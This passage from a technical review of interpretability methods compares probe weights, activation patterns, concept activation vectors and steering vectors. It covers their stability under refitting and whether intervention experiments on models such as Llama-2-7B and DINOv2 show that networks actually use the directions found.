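Regression in the opposite direction can separate the two. Instead of predicting a label from the activations, we predict each activation dimension from both labels:

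xⱼ = cⱼ + bⱼ × truth + dⱼ × polarity + noise

Here truth is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and polarity is 1 for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones. With only the truth label, the coefficient on truth would be the difference between the class means. In the example, that difference would be bⱼ + 0.6dⱼ, because the share of affirmative statements is 0.6 higher among true statements than among false ones. Including both labels separates bⱼ from dⱼ.

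The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues finally used works this way. It comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who regress activations on truth and polarity and keep the part that belongs to truth. Tiwari and colleagues chose it because it has no penalty to set. It still has sampling error, but far less of it comes from collinearity. The variance inflation factor for bⱼ depends only on the correlation between the two labels, which is 0.6 here:

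1 / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.56

The standard error is therefore only 25% larger than it would be with uncorrelated labels. Correlations among the thousands of activation dimensions don't affect any single entry, because each dimension has its own regression.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to many labels at once. They call their method an encoding probe, which is a forward model in Haufe and colleagues' terms. They use ridge regression to predict the activations of speech and text models from a combination of acoustic, phonetic, speaker, grammatical and word features. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained share of the variance rises.

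The main reason given for reversing the direction is that the accuracies of ordinary probes are hard to compare. A property can be easy to detect even if it accounts for very little of the variation in the activations. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker influences the activations more. The encoding probe measures both contributions on the same scale.

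An encoding probe also helps with correlated properties. An ordinary probe can identify parts of speech fairly well from the word alone, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. With an encoding probe, the researcher checks whether grammatical labels improve the prediction of activations when the words are already predictors. If they don't, the ordinary probe's success may only reflect the identity of the words.

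This measures only what each group of labels adds beyond the others. If two groups contain nearly the same information, both will seem unimportant, even if together they explain a great deal. Shen and colleagues recommend also removing both groups together, which reveals such cases. The result also depends on which labels the researcher included, because an omitted property can make a correlated one look important.

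Shen and colleagues checked stability for one speech model and one text model by repeating the procedure with ten additional random seeds. The 95% confidence intervals for the average differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide. But the seeds mainly change which moments or words the researchers sample from a fixed set of recordings. The training and test data contained the same speakers, so the check doesn't show how much the results would vary with new speakers.

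### How quickly concept vectors settle

Vision researchers call the direction of a concept probe a concept activation vector. Been Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 as part of a method called TCAV. To find a direction for "striped", for example, the researcher trains a linear classifier to separate images of stripes from randomly chosen images. The vector changes if the random images do, and Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the choice of random images matters.

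For penalized logistic regression, the variance of the vector, summed over its entries, provably falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The proof assumes that the vector approaches a fixed limit as N grows and that the random examples surround the average concept example. Similar results hold for SVMs and mean differences.

The experiments used values of N from 10 to 300, with 50 vectors fitted at each value, on models for images, text, tables, and images combined with text. Curves of the form a/N + b summarize the results, and the theory predicts that b should be zero. The table shows the variability given by the fitted curves for a layer of ResNet-50 and a layer of BERT, a text model.

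| Method | ResNet-50, N = 10 | ResNet-50, N = 300 | BERT, N = 10 | BERT, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Mean difference | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

With 30 times as many random examples, variability should fall to a thirtieth. It fell nearly that far for the mean difference in BERT, but only to about a fifth or a seventh for logistic regression, and by less than half for the SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/N in every setting, which seems to overstate it for the SVM. The default SVM software uses a randomized optimizer, which could add variation that more examples don't remove.

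For stable vectors, they recommend the mean difference with as many random examples as the budget allows. They also cite an estimate that it is about 46 times as fast as logistic regression. The results support this recommendation, but the promise that doubling N halves the variance covers only part of the problem. They used the same concept images in every refit of their main experiments, and a new set of those images would also change the vector. For a mean difference with n concept images and equal spread in both groups,

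variance is proportional to 1/n + 1/N

Many concepts have only about 50 images. With n = 50, raising N from 50 to 300 lowers the second term by 83% but the total by only 42%. Adding random images can never lower the total by more than half. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept images also generally made the vectors more stable.

The penalty, the layer and the scaling of the activations also affected variability. Stronger penalties gave less variable vectors, but some of that reduction may occur only because a penalty shortens the vector, which lowers the summed variance even if the direction is no more stable. Measuring the cosine similarity between the refitted vectors would separate these two effects. In a small model of income data, different starting points for the optimizer made almost no difference, so the variation came mostly from the choice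 of random examples.

Wenkmann and Garreau also report that the different methods gave very similar vectors. This seems to conflict with the language-model results, where weights and mean differences differ greatly. The number of examples could explain the discrepancy. When a logistic probe is fitted with a penalty on a few hundred examples and many more dimensions than examples, the data provide little information about the covariance within classes, and the weights stay closer to the mean difference. With thousands of examples, the fit can use the covariance much more.

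### Why scores can stay unstable

In TCAV, the researcher then uses the vector to calculate, for each image of a zebra, whether moving the activation slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it would. A score near 1 means that the move consistently raises the output, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

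Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of these scores often stopped falling even while the vectors kept settling. The reason is that the score uses only the sign of each effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, analyze this with a simple model. Suppose the true effect for one image is μ, and the estimate has a standard error of σ/√N. The probability of a positive estimate is then

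Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is a coin toss for any N. The estimate itself gets closer and closer to zero, but it is still positive half of the time. If μ is 0.04σ, the sign is correct in 66% of samples at N = 100 and in 98% at N = 2,500. Images with very small effects therefore do settle, but they need far more random examples than the 300 in the experiments.

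The same thing happens to any yes-or-no conclusion drawn from a probe. However precise the estimate becomes, refitting can still change the sign of a weight near zero, or whether a structure coefficient of about 0.3 passes a cut-off of 0.3.

Small effects probably explain only part of the plateau. In the BERT layer above, the fitted curves give the TCAV score a standard deviation of 0.15 at N = 300 with logistic vectors, but only 0.04 with mean differences. The logistic vectors were still varying at that point, which could account for some of the remaining variation in the scores.

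Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several vectors and averaging their TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that each vector then has fewer examples and is noisier. Their model gives the following results for one image when five vectors share the examples:

| True effect, in standard errors of the single vector | Single vector: average (SD) | Five vectors: average (SD) |
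|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.22) |
| 2 | 0.98 (0.15) | 0.81 (0.17) |

Splitting the examples helps a great deal when the concept has no effect. When the concept has a clear effect, splitting pulls the average toward 0.5 and makes the score slightly more variable. So Wenkmann and Garreau's advice helps avoid false alarms about neutral concepts, but it makes real effects look weaker.

Schnoor and colleagues propose fitting one vector to all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no sign with a gradual score, Φ(α × estimated effect). The number α sets how steeply the score rises from 0 to 1. One choice of α gives the same average as the split method. In their model, the variance with this choice is no higher than with the split method, and it is about a third lower for neutral concepts.

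They consider a different choice, α = √N/σ, to be the most principled. It divides the estimated effect by its standard error, so an effect one standard error above zero scores 0.84 and one two standard errors above scores 0.98. If the estimates are normally distributed and no effect size was more likely than another beforehand, this score is the probability that the true effect is positive. Even with this choice, the score for a concept with no effect doesn't converge as the researcher adds examples. It remains equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because α grows as fast as the standard error shrinks. With a fixed α, the score would converge to 0.5, but it would no longer be a probability.

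## Intervention tests: does a stable reading show what the network uses?

Refitting a probe can show that its activation pattern or weights are repeatable, but not that the network uses the direction they define. Activations contain plenty of information that later layers don't use. If a model's activations differ between news articles and other texts, a probe may find the same direction in every sample, even if the model never uses it to predict the next word.

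An intervention tests whether the network uses a direction. The researcher runs the network, changes the activation along the direction, lets the later layers continue, and compares the output with what it should be if the property had changed. If the network doesn't use the direction, the output stays about the same, however stable the direction was.

Emneby and colleagues did this in two networks, comparing least-squares probes, ridge probes and a direction trained on the results of interventions. They trained the direction with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until changing activations along it has the desired effect on the output. DAS does not optimize for how well the direction predicts the property, which makes it a useful reference for the probes.

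### A toy transformer with known beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained the smaller network, a transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions, in 2024 to predict sequences of three symbols. A random process with three hidden states generates the symbols. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state but can calculate the probability of each state. These three probabilities are called the belief, and they contain all the information the past symbols give about the next one. An exact formula gives the correct prediction for any belief.

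Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to all 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability, so there was no sampling error. They then changed an activation by the smallest amount that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief, and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for that belief.

| Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
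|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

Both losses are mean squared errors. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each method finds a plane. Each angle given is the larger of the two angles between a pair of planes.

The least-squares probe has a decoding loss about 42 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but moving activations in its plane has almost no effect on the output. A stability test could not have revealed this problem, because refitting the probe to the same complete set of sequences would give the same weights. Testing on held-out sequences didn't reveal it either, since the least-squares probe's loss was still lower there (0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for ridge).

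A single principal component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Judging by the variances, it contributes less than a billionth of the variation in the probe's score. With so little variance, it may be mostly rounding error, and it would practically vanish from an activation pattern. Emneby and colleagues do not explain why it covaries with the beliefs at all.

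A combination of components could change the output even if no single component does. Emneby and colleagues therefore used DAS to search all combinations of the seven components with the most weight, which together hold over 99.9% of the squared weight. They found no direction that changed the output.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

For the language model, Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 names of people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit the model produces gives the decade. The probes predict the birth year, scaled to a variance of 1, from the 4,096 activation dimensions in layer 8 at the end of the name.

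The intervention replaces the value along the direction in one person's activation with the value from another person's, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its answer for the first person should move toward the 1980s. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer after the intervention and the second person's birth decade.

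| Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Swaps along the least-squares direction leave the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swaps along the ridge direction roughly halve it. If every swap moved the model's answer the same fraction of the way from its original value to the second person's decade, that fraction would be 28% for ridge and 32% for DAS, so even the best direction gives only partial control.

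A lower loss also doesn't quite prove that the birth year moved from one person to the other. The swap might only erase the first person's birth year, leaving the model to guess the average decade. If the model's original answers were accurate, that would halve the loss too. Heinzerling and Inui earlier found directions that change the model's answers about such numbers, which makes a real transfer more plausible.

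Unlike in the toy model, held-out data did reveal a problem with least squares. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the names, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on those names to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. Sampling error can explain the increase. With 6,400 examples and 4,096 weights, theory predicts a held-out loss of about

0.05 / (1 − 4,096/6,400)² = 0.39

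They also checked which principal components are related to birth year, using half the names to find the components and the other half to measure each component's covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 fell outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance. So a small minority of components is clearly related to birth year, while the least-squares probe puts most of its weight on components where intervening has little effect.

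The other 3,976 components may still contain some information. If 4,000 components each correlated with birth year at only 0.01, nearly all would fall within three standard errors of zero, yet together they would explain 40% of the variance. Statistical tests on single components can't rule this out. As in the toy model, DAS searched for an effective combination, this time among the 100 components with the most weight. It found none, but those 100 hold only 34.8% of the squared weight.

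### When the penalty is too large

As the ridge penalty grows, the Llama probe's direction first turns toward the DAS direction and then away from it. The angle between them is smallest at the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. A very large penalty gives the covariance direction, which is the activation pattern of an unpenalized probe. So on this task, moderately penalized weights are a better guide to what the network uses than the activation pattern is.

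Noise in the highest-variance component could explain why. As calculated earlier, its variance of 25,570 gives it a chance covariance of about 1.8 with the target. A component with a variance of 4 and a true correlation of 0.3 has a covariance of 0.6, so the covariance direction can point more toward noise than toward signal. At λ = 10,000, the ridge formula divides each covariance by the component's variance plus 1.25, which gives the high-variance component a weight of 0.00007 and the other a weight of 0.11. Scaling the activation dimensions first might also help.

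In the toy model, the intervention loss increased again at large penalties, but the angle to DAS did not. This may be partly because a larger penalty shrinks the weights, so the activation has to change more to move the probe's reading by the same amount. With weights half as large, it has to change twice as much. The Llama swaps don't have this problem because they depend only on the weight vector's direction, not its length.

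### How large a change is fair?

Even so, the Llama swaps are larger along directions in which activations vary more. A typical swap along the ridge direction is about 14 times as large as one along the least-squares direction. If the network were equally sensitive to both directions, the least-squares swap would have only about a fourteenth of the effect. The experiment shows that natural variation along the least-squares direction has little effect, but not that a larger change would also have little effect.

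Emneby and colleagues chose natural-sized changes, citing a warning by Makelov and colleagues that unnatural activation values can trigger pathways the network doesn't normally use, which would make an irrelevant direction look important.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions ranging from discriminant weights to the class-mean difference. It scales each intervention so that all of them change the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could seem more effective only because its intervention was larger. The paper cautions, however, that interventions that disrupt neutral text equally need not disrupt the task equally.

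### Making a classifier ignore the background

Fel and colleagues tested the range from weights to covariances because they wanted to stop an image classifier from relying on the background. In their version of the Waterbirds dataset, all 2,066 training images show either a land bird on land or a water bird on water, so a classifier can fit the training labels perfectly using only the background.

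They estimated a direction for the background in the activations of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. They then trained a new classifier on these activations, with a penalty for relying on that direction. The test images show every bird on both backgrounds. They judged the classifier by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the mean difference between water and land backgrounds, and about 80% when it was the weights of a logistic probe. Fel and colleagues then tried a series of directions from continuum regression, where γ = 0 gives the least-squares weights and γ = 1 gives the mean difference. At γ = 0, accuracy was 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction approached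 the first principal component.

They describe this as steady improvement from weights toward the pattern, which is accurate up to the plateau. But the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better near γ = 1.5 than at the mean difference, so the mean difference isn't a clear optimum.

The earlier suppressor example shows why penalizing the weight direction can fail. In that example, only x₁ contains the signal, the probe's weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Now take a classifier that adds x₁ and x₂. Its weights (1, 1) are at right angles to the probe's weights, so a penalty along (1, −1) wouldn't affect it. But its score rises by 1 when the signal rises by 1, and a penalty along the pattern would penalize this dependence.

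However, the experiment may exaggerate the pattern's advantage. Fel and colleagues estimated the continuum directions from 512 validation images in 384 dimensions, so the least-squares direction probably contained a lot of sampling error. Their penalty is also proportional to the average squared activation along the direction, which makes it weaker for low-variance directions at the same setting, and they used the same settings for the mean difference and the logistic weights. Tuning the penalty separately for each direction would make the comparison fairer.

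The three experiments agree that unpenalized weights do badly, but not on where the best direction lies.

| | Toy transformer | Llama-2-7B | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Belief about three hidden states | Birth year | Land or water background |
| Examples per dimension | All possible sequences | About 2 | About 1.3 |
| What changes | The network's activations | The network's activations | The training of a new classifier |
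| Success means | Output matches the new belief | Answer moves to the other person's decade | Classifier ignores the background |
| Least-squares direction | Almost no effect | No effect | 61–63% accuracy |
| Covariance direction | About as close to DAS as the best ridge probe | Further from DAS than the best ridge probe | On the plateau |

The Llama and Waterbirds results may differ because their covariances contain different amounts of noise. Each validation bird appears on both backgrounds, so differences between individual birds largely cancel in the mean difference. The differences between 8,000 people don't cancel in this way, and Llama has a component with a very large variance. The Waterbirds result doesn't show which directions DINOv2 itself uses, since only the new classifier had to ignore the background.

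### Stable steering vectors that push the wrong way

Researchers often change a language model's behavior by adding a class-mean difference to its activations. When used this way, the difference is called a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the answer that shows the behavior and those for the answer that doesn't.

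The vectors were quite stable. For most behaviors, a vector from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 questions, although the smaller set was part of the larger one, which raises the similarity. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

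A steering vector is an average of individual differences, and it can be stable even when those differences point in very different directions. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviors that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behavior have the same length, the average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviors and less than 0.25 for the hardest. With an average cosine of 0.25, steering vectors computed from two separate sets of 250 questions would still have a cosine of about 0.94 with each other. Adding questions would make the vector more stable without bringing the individual differences closer to it.

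In the thesis, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when either of two measures was higher. One is this average cosine between the individual differences and the vector. The other is the distance along the vector between the means of the two kinds of answers, in standard deviations. These are correlations in one model, and both measures may simply reflect how close the behavior comes to having a single direction in the activations.

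Stability itself was a less dependable predictor. Behaviors whose vectors settled quickly tended to be easier to steer. But the thesis compared seven prompt formats for building the vectors, and the formats whose vectors settled fastest did not steer better. With some formats, ten questions were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviors. Cosines between vectors from different formats were only 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. All the tests used the same prompt format, though, which may have favored vectors built with it.

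### Interpreting success and failure

Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found an average gain of 0.124 from mean-difference steering. The gain was close to zero for random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions scaled to disrupt unrelated prompts as much as mean-difference steering did. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, but according to the paper, it doesn't show that the direction uniquely represents the behavior.

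A single random direction is a weaker control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction at high strength changed the measured behavior by 6.6 percentage points. Steering along the probe's direction had a much larger effect, but without a control, we could not have ruled out that part of it came from disturbing the model in general.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret if the researcher tries only one direction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered along the weights of a logistic probe that detects when a model carries an error forward in its reasoning. This worked no better than steering along random directions, and the paper concludes that the probe "reads a signal it cannot control". Given the results of Emneby and colleagues, the weights may be the problem, and steering along a class-mean difference or the weights of a more strongly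 penalized probe might still have an effect.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) can separate these explanations because it compares a probe's weights, the mean difference and a direction optimized to change the model's answer. If the optimized direction changes the answer and the weights don't, the problem is how the direction was estimated. If the optimized direction also fails, adding a fixed vector at that layer may be too simple an intervention.

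Sometimes the choice between weights and mean difference hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 between them in three of four cases. In the fourth, where the classes overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80. Calculating this cosine first takes little compute and helps determine whether two steering experiments would differ much.

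### Detecting, describing and changing

A direction that is good for changing a property can be poor at detecting it. In the birth-year experiment, the DAS direction has the largest effect on the model's answers but explains only about 31% of the variance in birth year. The ridge probe explains 72% on held-out names, and even the inert least-squares probe explains 62%.

A probe used for detection should be tested for accuracy on new data, including the kinds of data it will be used on. Its weights don't have to be stable as long as its scores are. If the goal is to describe how activations differ when the property is present, the activation pattern or the mean difference should be used, and it needs to be stable because the direction itself is the result. If the goal is to change the network's behavior, the direction has to be tested by intervention, however accurate or stable the probe is.

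Removing a property from activations can take both readings. In the suppressor example, removing the part of each activation along the weights (1, −1) leaves (x₁ + x₂)/2 in both features, which still contains half the signal. Removing the part along the pattern (1, 0) eliminates the signal, but also all of x₁. LEACE, an erasure method that Fel and colleagues discuss, uses the weights to measure how much signal is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern:

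(x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) × (1, 0) = (x₂, x₂)

The signal is gone, and the noise in x₁ remains.

LEACE removes only the information a linear probe can detect. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a middle layer of DINOv2 while training the whole network, the area under the ROC curve for a refitted linear background probe fell to 0.59 at that layer. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.
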